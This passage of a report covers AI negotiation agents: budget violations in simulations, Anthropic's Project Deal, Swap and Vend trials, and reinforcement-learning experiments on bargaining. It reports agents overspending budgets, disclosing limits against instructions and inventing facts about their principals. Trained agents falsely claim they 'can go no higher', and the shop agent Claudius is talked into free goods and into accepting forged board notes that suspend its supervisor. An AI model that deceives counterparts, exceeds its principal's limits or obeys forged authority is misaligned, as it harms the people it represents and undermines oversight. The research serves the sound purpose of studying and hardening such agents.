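| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, but it exceeded its budget about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. A user who chose an agent by the prices it negotiates could easily miss the overspending.

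No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so all the violations came from the three tighter budgets. The iPhone purchase, on a $500 budget, was one of them. In the hardest cases, the budget was below the seller's cost, so the right outcome was no deal, but some agents made one anyway at either the buyer's or the seller's expense. These conditions are unusually difficult, and violation rates in ordinary shopping would probably be lower. But a software check on each price, like the one Liang and Xu recommend, would prevent every budget violation.

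Some buyers whose budget was 20% above the retail price paid more than retail. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked early on what the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary, and the seller used the figure as an anchor. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

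Some buyers with tight budgets had the opposite problem and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a final one, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this most. An agent needs a rule for walking away as well as one for holding firm, or it will waste time on deals it can't make.

Buyers with more money also bargained less. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budgets. Part of this difference is automatic, because a buyer who can't pay more than the seller's cost either gets a large discount or makes no deal. But Zhu and colleagues also saw agents with ample budgets accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget. These agents treated the most they were allowed to pay as a good price. The buyer of the bicycle should therefore give the agent two numbers, a fair point of $70 to bargain toward and a limit of $100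 that it must never exceed.

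## Trials with real goods: what happened when agents dealt for people

The chairs, houses and iPhones in those simulations were imaginary. In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade its employees' real belongings, and the employees handed over whatever their agents had sold. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, describes what happened. The company followed it in September 2026 with Project Swap, a more controlled market in books. It had also put AI agents in charge of small shops, where many customers were more interested in getting things for free than in buying them.

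### One market, run four times

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered for Project Deal. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, the employee it represented received a gift card for $100 plus whatever the agent had earned, minus whatever it had spent.

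The agents traded for a week on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Their turns came up at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in or approve a price once trading had begun. (Anthropic adds that this isn't how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.)

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants found out which market was real only after they answered a survey about all four. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listed items.

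So nobody exchanged goods at a price that Haiku had negotiated. The comparison between the two models comes largely from deals that were never carried out, although the goods, their owners and the prices the owners had asked for were real.

### What the better model was worth

The table shows what difference it made to have Opus rather than Haiku. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the model had no effect.

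| | With Opus instead of Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare what the same item sold for in different markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. Each estimate is about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. Missing deals may have hurt the people Haiku represented more than the worse prices did. In the real market, the average participant took part in about five deals, counting purchases and sales, so two fewer is a large drop.

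Another of Anthropic's figures probably overstates the gap. Opus agents sold at an average price of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents, a difference of $5.55, but the two groups bought different goods. When Anthropic compared similar goods, the buyer's model accounted for only $2.45.

Better haggling may not explain all of the advantage either. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 that Haiku sold for $35. Opus asked for $60 and several interested agents bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. The asking prices account for $20 of the $30 difference, and some of the rest came from finding more than one bidder. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates could overstate the model's effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

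### Splitting the difference on a bicycle

In Project Deal, an agent bought a second-hand bicycle for an employee called Rowan, who had asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent advertised for a bicycle of any kind and said it had up to $100. The seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed some work, for about $75. Rowan's agent agreed that $75 would be fair for one in good condition, brought up the tyres and the latch, and asked, "How about we meet in the middle at $55?" The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the two agents agreed on that price.

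Splitting the difference sounds like a fairness norm, but a strange one, because the midpoint depends only on the two prices named. If the seller's agent had asked for $95 and received the same reply of $55, the rule would have given $75 for the same bicycle. Neither agent mentioned what similar bicycles sell for or tried to work out what each side stood to gain. The buyer's "middle" figure of $55 was halfway between $75 and $35, but nobody had offered $35.

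It seems more likely that the agents had a habit of compromising between whatever figures they had named. When Haiku represented the same seller in a mixed market, the same buyer got the same bicycle for $38. Agents that shared an idea of what the bicycle should cost would presumably have settled on closer prices, but agents with that habit could easily end up $27 apart.

One bicycle sale can't settle whether the agent was following a norm about the result or just a habit of meeting halfway. The habit is useful, since it closed the sale in a few messages, and people do it too. But a seller who expects it will open higher, as with the agents that match concessions dollar for dollar. Researchers could test for a norm by changing only the opening price. An agent with a norm about the result should at some point refuse to split the difference, rather than keep proposing the midpoint when the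 seller opens at $95 or $150.

The buyer's agent also made two moves that a tougher counterpart could have used against it. It announced its budget before it had met a seller, then pleaded poverty ("I ain't got much"). The seller's agent didn't ask for $99 or point out the contradiction. The plea was an act that Rowan had requested, so even in this friendly market an agent made an insincere appeal for a lower price. It is impossible to tell from a single sale whether the plea affected the price.

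### Telling an agent to be tough

Some participants wanted a hard bargainer, including one who asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. A different participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide which participants had asked for aggressive negotiation, then compared their results with everyone else's.

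Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also told Claude in their interviews that they wanted prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining advantage was around $1, which could easily be chance. The data showed no clear difference in how likely their items were to sell. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which is also not a meaningful difference.

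The result suggests that adding an adjective to the instructions accomplishes little beyond what the asking price already does. This fits earlier experiments, in which a number in the prompt often had more influence than a description of the situation. Toughness may still help, because asking for a high price is itself a way of being tough, and adjusting for asking prices removes that part of what a hard bargainer does.

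The participants also chose their own instructions. People who asked for aggression may have owned different things, or valued them differently, and 69 people are too few to separate those differences from the effect of the instructions. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents does affect how well the agents perform.

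In Project Swap, the researchers set the agents' instructions themselves. They re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, keeping the same people and books in each condition. According to Anthropic, the model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. If that holds for other products, a user who wants a better deal should spend more effort on choosing an agent than on telling it to be ruthless.

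The agents in Project Deal could follow instructions about style. Rowan's agent stayed in character through several listings, including one for a plush dog that it sold with a speech about drought and dust storms. But an instruction to be aggressive doesn't tell an agent what to do when the seller asks for $75, so the agent may use a gruffer tone and still split the difference.

### Whether people notice a worse deal

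Participants whose agents ran on Haiku got worse prices and fewer deals, but they didn't seem to notice. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

An average on this kind of scale can hide disagreement. If half the raters thought the buyer had been cheated and the other half thought the seller had, the average would still be about 4. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem. They favoured Opus by 0.22 of a point, but the difference wasn't significant.

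Anthropic also asked people to rank the four bundles of goods that their agents had bought and sold. In the mixed markets, 28 people had Opus as their agent once and Haiku once. Seventeen preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku bundle. The result would have been significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so this test could only have detected a strong preference. It is weak evidence either way about whether people can tell the difference.

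In one respect these participants were better placed to notice than ordinary users would be, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets. Somebody whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't usually find out that another agent would have got $65. But they answered before they had exchanged anything, and in most of the markets the deals never took effect. They may also have seen the lower price and not cared, since getting rid of an unwanted snowboard can easily matter more than $2.68.

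This makes it harder to rely on customers to drop an agent that concedes too much. A principal sees a completed sale at a plausible price, but not the sales the agent failed to make. An agent would then earn good reviews and renewals by closing deals and being pleasant to use, even if it gave up an eighth of the price each time. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. A company with thousands of similar purchases could spot the loss by comparing prices, but someone buying one bicycle would have no other purchases to compare it with.

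### What an agent knows about its principal

In Project Swap, employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. After a five-minute chat about what they liked to read, each sent an agent to find a better one. The employees also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. An agent's ranking agreed with its employee's on 61% of pairs of books.

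Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents ranked about 27 of them correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but it is a weak basis for trading. An agent that relied on its ranking to swap one of those books for another would leave its principal worse off nearly two times in five, if the pair were typical. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

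The bicycle example has assumed that the buyer's agent knows the buyer's limit. Suppose that in a hurried interview the buyer says $100, but would rather have no bicycle than pay more than $85. If the seller's limit is $40, an equal split is $62.50, not the $70 the agent would calculate. Under Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, the agent should agree to $82 a little over half the time, but it thinks it should agree about 70% of the time. The agent would be too generous even though nobody had deceived it, and no amount of scepticism toward the seller would help.

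Project Deal's interviews were short too. One agent guessed its principal's taste correctly but bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Because nobody could intervene, he had no chance to tell the agent that he had one.

Agents also made up facts about their principals. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for a slow reply and said life had been busy with a move to a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. This invention did no harm, but an agent that invents a house move could also invent a rival offer or a minimum price. The counterpart would then face a false claim that no human had decided to make, so asking whether the other person is sincere wouldn't catch it.

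### A market where nobody pushed

Project Deal's participants had little reason to test each other's agents. They were colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, and the man who didn't want to seem like a haggler gave that as his reason. They had volunteered and were spending money their employer had provided, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

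The models on both sides also came from one company. When one Claude agent proposes to split the difference and another accepts, they may share a habit. An agent from a different developer might have answered the $55 offer by repeating $75. Project Deal can't show how Rowan's agent would have responded to that, or to a seller who had studied it beforehand.

Neither trial tested how agents respond to sincere and insincere claims about fairness, though Project Deal came fairly close to having the data needed to do so. Sellers had told Claude their minimum prices as well as their asking prices, so researchers could check whether an agent's claim about its lowest price was true. If they had also asked each participant before trading began what price they considered fair, they could have distinguished seller's agents that reported their principal's honest view from those that argued fairness because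 it sounded persuasive.

### Shops where customers tried to win concessions

The shops put agents under the pressure that these markets lacked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's partner, the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, did the physical work. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was the seller, and its customers were the counterparts. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, with instructions to make a profit.

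The employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave way much more easily on money. Customers talked it into providing numerous discount codes, and others used those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

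The case for those later reductions resembles the bicycle seller's argument about the going rate. Once Claudius had given one customer a discount, the next could truthfully cite it as the price other people paid. A seller who gets $82 from a buyer's agent gives the next seller the same kind of evidence. An appeal to what others pay is therefore weaker if the others dealt with the same agent, because that agent's earlier concessions may have set the price.

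Claudius could agree with an argument for firmness and still not act on it. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Besides being too generous, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of them to sell for less than it had paid. Anthropic later reported that employees had goaded it into selling cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind. An agent that tracked its own gain would have noticed both the loss and the missed profit.

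At the Wall Street Journal, the customers were nearly 70 journalists, who twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, according to PYMNTS. The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged board meeting notes that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the shop lost more than $1,000 within three weeks, and that Claudius justified buying the PlayStation as a marketing expense.

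| Appeal | What the agent gave up |
|---|---|
| Coaxing on Slack | Discount codes and free items |
| Discounts that other customers had received | Reductions on prices already quoted |
| The shop's "communist roots" | Payment for the entire stock |
| Forged notes of a board meeting | The supervisor's control, and payment for the entire stock again |

The appeal to communism was the closest any of these trials came to a feigned fairness claim. The journalists argued for a principle about how to share goods, presumably without believing it, and Claudius gave in completely. The shop's agent should refuse a price of zero, however sincere the customer is, because it is below the shop's reservation value.

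The published accounts mostly describe the appeals that worked and don't count those that failed, so they don't show how often appeals succeed.

### What the safeguards changed

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers the changes that the company and Andon Labs made to the project in Anthropic's offices. They moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They also let it always see what it had paid for its stock and collect payment before placing an order, and they instructed it to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as this phase went on.

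Anthropic judged that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both were more realistic. The procedures also addressed the problem of selling metal cubes at a loss, since an agent that has looked up an item's cost is less likely to sell below it by accident.

The researchers also added a second agent as chief executive, which they named Seymour Cash. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both gave up the shop's revenue entirely, whereas a discount usually gives up only part of the price. The fall in discounts alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how much firmer the shop had become.

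Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive agent, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. If a supervisor approves 89% of requests, customers have good reason to keep making them. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money despite Cash. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to agree to a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

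Anthropic suspects that much of this softness comes from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This is plausible but untested, because nobody ran a shop with a model that had the same abilities but different training. Better prompts did reduce the unwise discounts.

Sales may also have improved partly because the customers, Anthropic's employees, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Many had moved on to other tricks. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for the same name for the new chief executive, which was an agent. Claudius then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The researchers had to take back control.

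Anthropic let the newsroom's journalists test both the original setup and the one with improved safeguards, and the improved one failed against the forged board notes. The Decoder reports that Claudius and its supervisor both accepted the document without question. It suggests that limits on how much text a model can handle at once may help explain why Claudius broke its rules.

A forged board decision is easier to guard against than a false claim about fairness. The operator could change the agent's authority only through a channel that customers can't write to, and the agent could ignore every other document, however official it looked. But a customer's view of a fair price has to come from the customer, so the agent has to read it and decide how much to concede.

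## Training and design experiments: teaching an agent when to hold and when to give way

A developer who wants a firmer agent can train the language model on practice negotiations, or have a formula set every price while the model only writes the messages. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026. The approaches differ in cost, honesty, and how they handle a counterpart who won't concede.

### Paying a model for the surplus it keeps

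In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Researchers call the score a *verifiable reward* when a program can calculate it from the outcome, without a person or another model judging it. Negotiation suits this method because a program needs only the final price and the two parties' limits to calculate the score.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to bargain for a buyer. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training. They bargained for up to six rounds over each of 802 real Amazon products, and neither knew the other's limit. The software blocked any offer below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from a seller's mistake.

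For a deal at price *P*, the buyer's reward is

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* is the seller's cost. In the bicycle sale, this gives 0.5 for a price of $70, 0.3 for $82 and 0.02 for $99. No deal scores 0. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any purchase scores below zero, so the agent learns to walk away. Offering more than the budget ends the talks with a score of −1.

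In each training step, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the eight attempts at the same product and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The buyer's behaviour went through four stages:

1. In steps 0 to 12, it stopped opening close to its budget and learned to open much lower.
2. In steps 12 to 20, it opened so low that sellers kept walking away, and its deal rate reached its lowest point.
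3. In steps 20 to 30, it raised its openings slightly and made more deals.
4. In steps 30 to 60, it lowered them again, but kept sellers talking for longer and still closed about 90% of deals.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion, which in one of their examples included a false claim. Bargaining over a $70 cologne, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and then paid its whole $56 budget. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and got the cologne for $30 after saying, "I can go no higher," although it could have gone $26 higher.

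On 128 new products, training raised the deal rate from 73% to 92%, and the buyer's share of the surplus in those deals from 24% to 84%. GPT-5.4, the best of the untrained models, also closed 92% of deals but kept only 44% of the surplus. Some of this skill carried over to a stronger seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of deals and kept 41% of the surplus, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91% and kept 18%.

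### Pleading, insulting and unyielding sellers

Liu and colleagues then instructed the seller to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost every offer. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. The last column converts the trained buyer's share into a price for the bicycle.

| Seller | Before training | GPT-5.4 | After training | Equivalent bicycle price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
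| Neutral | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.84 | $50 |
| Pleading | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.70 | $58 |
| Insulting | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 | $70 |
| Unyielding | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 | $92 |

Training helped in every case, but with pleading sellers it helped less than the table suggests, because the trained buyer closed only 77% of deals while GPT-5.4 closed 89%. If failed negotiations count as zero, the trained buyer averages about 0.54 and GPT-5.4 about 0.37.

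The bottom row is less reassuring, because a seller who kept refusing still got 87% of the surplus. Liu and colleagues describe the agent as resilient since the other models did worse. The reward favors giving in, as paying $92 for the bicycle scores 0.13 and walking away scores 0. A real seller who discovered that the agent gives in would hold out against every buyer who used it. The practice seller never learned from earlier talks, so giving in did not worsen the buyer's later deals.

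None of these sellers sincerely believed that a high price was fair. The pleading seller had an ordinary cost but was told to sound desperate. The test therefore measures resistance to pressure and can't show whether the agent would treat a sincere seller differently.

### One seller and several buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a seller to negotiate with three buyers at once. The buyers were copies of the trained buyer from the April study. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it had to decide whom to bargain with. One buyer could pay 40% to 55% of the list price, another 65% to 80%, and the third 100% to 115%, but the seller didn't know which was which.

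The reward was the share of the gap between cost and list price that the seller captured. As before, failing to reach a deal scored 0, and breaking the rules, for instance by offering to sell below cost, scored −1. The seller first learned not to sell at a loss, then to close more deals at almost no profit. It learned to ask high prices and find the richest buyer only after about 30 of the 72 training steps.

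After training, the seller made a sale 83% of the time, almost always to the richest buyer, and captured 70% of the gap in those sales. GPT-5.1 made a sale 68% of the time and captured 18% of the gap. It contacted more buyers than the trained seller but sold to the richest in only 38% of its deals.

In the practice market, one buyer could always afford the list price, which isn't guaranteed in real markets. In a harder test, the seller faced five buyers with budgets drawn at random from 40% to 115% of the list price. About a third of the time, no buyer could pay the full list price. The trained seller failed to sell in 29% of the test markets, while GPT-5.1 failed in only 5%. The trained seller's average reward was still higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.40, but it may have partly learned to wait for a buyer who could pay the list price, because training always included one.

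### What a failed deal should cost

The score for walking away affects an agent's willingness to concede as much as the score for a good price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them lose many deals. When the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. The second stage, reinforcement learning, raised that rate to 99%, but the model's share of the surplus fell back to 40%, about where it had started.

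After reward-based training, the smaller model agreed to loss-making sales in 6.5% of the talks with o3-mini where no good deal was possible, up from 0.25% after imitation training. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave no surplus points for either a sensible refusal or a loss-making deal, so accepting never scored worse than refusing.

Even so, conceding quickly doesn't reliably save deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament between five older frontier models, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It had the lowest share of the surplus, 24%, and the lowest deal rate, 86%.

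Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) penalized failure more heavily in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*. They trained seller agents to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. A contract scored from 0 to 1 depending on its value to the seller, while no deal scored −0.3. Training raised the average score of their best 12-billion-parameter seller from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5.

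That penalty makes sense for a seller with no alternative, as in the experiment, but it would be dangerous for the bicycle buyer. If the $60 surplus is worth 1 point, a penalty of 0.3 equals $18. The agent would then pay $117 rather than walk away, unless other software enforced the $100 limit.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* bases its score on what people consider good bargaining. Its researchers had 180 participants compare pairs of negotiation transcripts, then fitted this formula for a buyer:

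MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Negotiation power is the drop from the seller's opening price to the final price, divided by the gap between the opening price and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio measures how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The formula predicted people's choices better than profit alone did.

With the formula in the buyer's prompt, models began to estimate the seller's cost and calculate how good each price was. Against a DeepSeek seller with a single product, six models' average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75, while their deal rate stayed at about 96%. Fine-tuning one 20-billion-parameter model on the transcripts people preferred raised its deal rate from 65% to 93% when several products were on offer, but hardly changed it for single products.

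MERIT would be a risky reward for a concession policy, because a seller can improve the buyer's score by opening higher. If the bicycle seller opens at $82 and comes down to $70, the buyer scores 1.86. If the seller opens at $130 and comes down to $82, the buyer scores 1.88, despite paying $12 more. Buying the right item also earns about 1.1 points at any price, so paying $99 scores far better than walking away. People may well prefer transcripts like these, but a seller could easily exploit an agent trained to maximise the score by opening with a high price.

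### Letting a formula set the price

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, propose a negotiation system for freight brokers, who hire carriers to move goods. (Wang and Bras work for a freight broker.) A clock-based concession formula sets every offer. If the broker uses a language model, the model only puts the offers into words.

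The broker's agent starts at a minimum rate and rises toward a target rate, but must never exceed a higher limit. It concedes quickly when the target is close to the minimum, because there is little to gain by holding out, and slowly when the gap is wide. The parameter β sets the speed of concession and equals 3 divided by the gap as a percentage of the minimum rate.

Fuel prices and other news can change the target during the talks. Suppose the minimum is $2,000, the target is $2,060 and there are ten rounds. The gap is 3%, so β is 1 and the offer rises by $6 a round, reaching $2,030 in round five. Then the target jumps to $2,300. The gap is now 15%, so β falls to 0.2 and the offer for round six would be only $2,023, which is $7 lower than the last one even though the broker has just decided that the job is worth more.

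To avoid this, the system finds the first point on the new schedule that is at least as high as its last offer and continues from there. Here that point is round seven, so the next offers are $2,050 and $2,098. If the target had fallen to $2,020, the broker would have stayed at $2,030. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the offers never go down, however often the target changes.

They tested the system in 115,125 simulated negotiations, most of them with scripted carriers. The table compares the system with two schedules whose β stayed fixed. Savings measure what share of the range between the minimum rate and the limit the broker kept in completed deals.

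| Pricing method | Deals closed | Savings | Withdrawn offers per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow schedule (β = 0.6) | 66.0% | 72% | 0.07 |
| Fast schedule (β = 2) | 72.3% | 64% | 0.26 |
| Adaptive system | 65.1% | 69% | 0 |

The slow schedule saved more and closed at least as many deals, so the adaptive system's main advantage is that it never withdraws an offer. That could matter more in practice, since a real carrier might take a withdrawn offer as bad faith and leave.

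In a smaller test, a 20-billion-parameter language model chose the prices itself. It closed 70% of deals with savings of 64%, while the adaptive system closed 64% with savings of 69%. Average savings were about the same when failed talks were counted as zero. The model did much better with the most stubborn carriers, closing 33% of those deals compared with the adaptive system's 4%.

That comparison favours the model, because its instructions allowed it to pay more than the target. The adaptive system stops at the target, which started halfway up the range, but the stubborn carriers walked away unless offers had reached 60% by round eight. The system therefore lost most of these deals because it stopped too low, and it would also lose them if the carriers sincerely thought a higher rate was fair.

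### Comparing the two approaches

The freight formula takes much less computation than Liu and colleagues' buyer, which went through about 30,000 practice negotiations and needs a 30-billion-parameter model for every message it sends. The formula needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and a small model can write the messages. An auditor can also recalculate every offer.

A trained model is more flexible than a formula. A formula that handles only price can't suggest adding the bicycle lock, or lower its estimate of the seller's gain after seeing a written offer from someone else, unless a programmer has planned for it. A rigid schedule of offers can also lose many deals. In the *MERIT* experiments, a buyer that steadily raised its offer from 50% to 100% of its budget closed only 36% of single-product deals with the DeepSeek seller.

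The formula has its clearest advantage when the other side tries persuasion. The trained buyer kept between 13% and 84% of the surplus, depending on how the seller behaved, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' formula makes the same offers to a pleading carrier as to a polite one. They argue that it also resists prompt injection because the pricing software never reads the carrier's messages.

But the system still has to turn a carrier's prose into a number. If a language model does this, an instruction injected into the prose could make it report the wrong number. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such attacks. When they tried their system against carriers run by language models, the broker's own messages came from templates.

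### Learning to lie and to disbelieve

An agent rewarded only for its own surplus has an incentive to exploit a seller's honesty. If the bicycle seller admits that $40 is the minimum, the agent gets the best possible score by paying exactly $40.

Such a reward can also teach an agent to lie. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models trained to maximise their own gain became more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and the training penalised drifting far from the original model. When both sides trained together, they settled into a one-sided pattern that destroyed much of the value of trading. Liu and colleagues' agents show the same tendency. Like the buyer who said it could "go no higher" than $30, the July seller misstated its limit, telling one buyer that it couldn't go below $34.99 for a stroller accessory. The seller had paid $18.75 for the accessory and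 sold it to another buyer for $32.50.

Such training may also teach an agent to disbelieve others. The April buyer practised against sellers who usually cut their prices a lot when pressed, so a seller's claim to have reached its limit was presumably false most of the time. An agent that learned to ignore such claims would do well in practice talks, then lose deals with people who were telling the truth. None of these studies measured whether this happens. The freight formula has the same weakness, since it ignores all claims.

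### Training for reciprocity

One alternative is to reward the agent for the two parties' combined gain. But the price of the bicycle doesn't change that gain, so the buyer's agent would pay $99 as readily as $41.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, showed how easily others can exploit agents trained this way. In their main game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, both players get a new rock-paper-scissors hand, and each knows only its own. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each claims some coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game reduces both in proportion.

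Two players average 27.5 a round if both always claim everything, and 50 if they tell the truth and let the one who values the coins more take them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy agents that got 27.5. Rewarding agents for their combined gain produced cooperative agents that got 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against a greedy agent, which got 50.6.

Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment. In simplified form, it reinforces a move according to

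own advantage + β × own recent advantages × other player's advantage

An *advantage* is how much better a move turned out than expected, and β is the weight on reciprocity. The last term favours moves that help the other player when the agent has done well lately and moves that hurt the other player when it has done badly, so designers don't have to program punishment separately.

The resulting agents averaged 41.6 with each other. Against greedy agents they got 26.2 and conceded 30.0, far less than the unconditional cooperators had. In the most telling test, a new agent trained solely to beat them learned to cooperate, because cooperating gave it the best results. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model on a low reasoning setting, learned to take advantage of it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

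The method isn't yet dependable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and an attempt with another model family failed completely. The agents also had to practise against earlier versions of themselves. Without that variety, they became greedy when the game was played without messages.

Training an agent to punish greed may also make it punish honest disagreement. In the coin game, both players can work out which division produces the most value, so a greedy claim is easy to recognise. In a sale, a seller who sincerely asks for $82 might look greedy to such an agent, just as Stastny and colleagues' tit-for-tat agents mistook another fairness rule for cheating. A single sale also has no later round in which the two sides can return to cooperating.

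*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) rewards agreement on shared values more directly. A language model scores the result of each dialogue from 0 to 5, and failed talks score 0. This encourages agents to find common ground, but an agent could also avoid a score of 0 by giving in.

### A reward that includes the penalty rule

A reward could instead teach the agent Yudkowsky's rule, which makes insisting on an unfair price unprofitable. As a hypothetical example, suppose the practice sellers will accept no less than $40 and the designer considers $70 fair, so a seller's fair gain is $30.

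Scoring each sale separately can't teach the agent to accept $82 about 70% of the time, because either always accepting or always refusing would score at least as well. The score has to cover many negotiations with a seller who makes the same demand:

score = buyer's average gain − any amount by which the seller's average gain exceeds $30

| How often the agent accepts $82 | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Penalty | Score |
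|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| 50% | $9.00 | $21.00 | $0 | 9.00 |
| 70% | $12.60 | $29.40 | $0 | 12.60 |
| 85% | $15.30 | $35.70 | $5.70 | 9.60 |
| Always | $18.00 | $42.00 | $12.00 | 6.00 |

The score peaks when the agent accepts about 71% of the time, which is the rule's limit. The same formula works for any higher price. The trainer must calculate the averages separately for each demand, or cheap purchases from other sellers would hide the overpayment.

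GRPO would need an adjustment because it compares attempts within a group, so a penalty shared equally by every attempt would cancel out. For each sale beyond the limit, the trainer would have to subtract the full $42 that the sale adds to the seller's gain, turning the buyer's $18 gain into a $24 loss.

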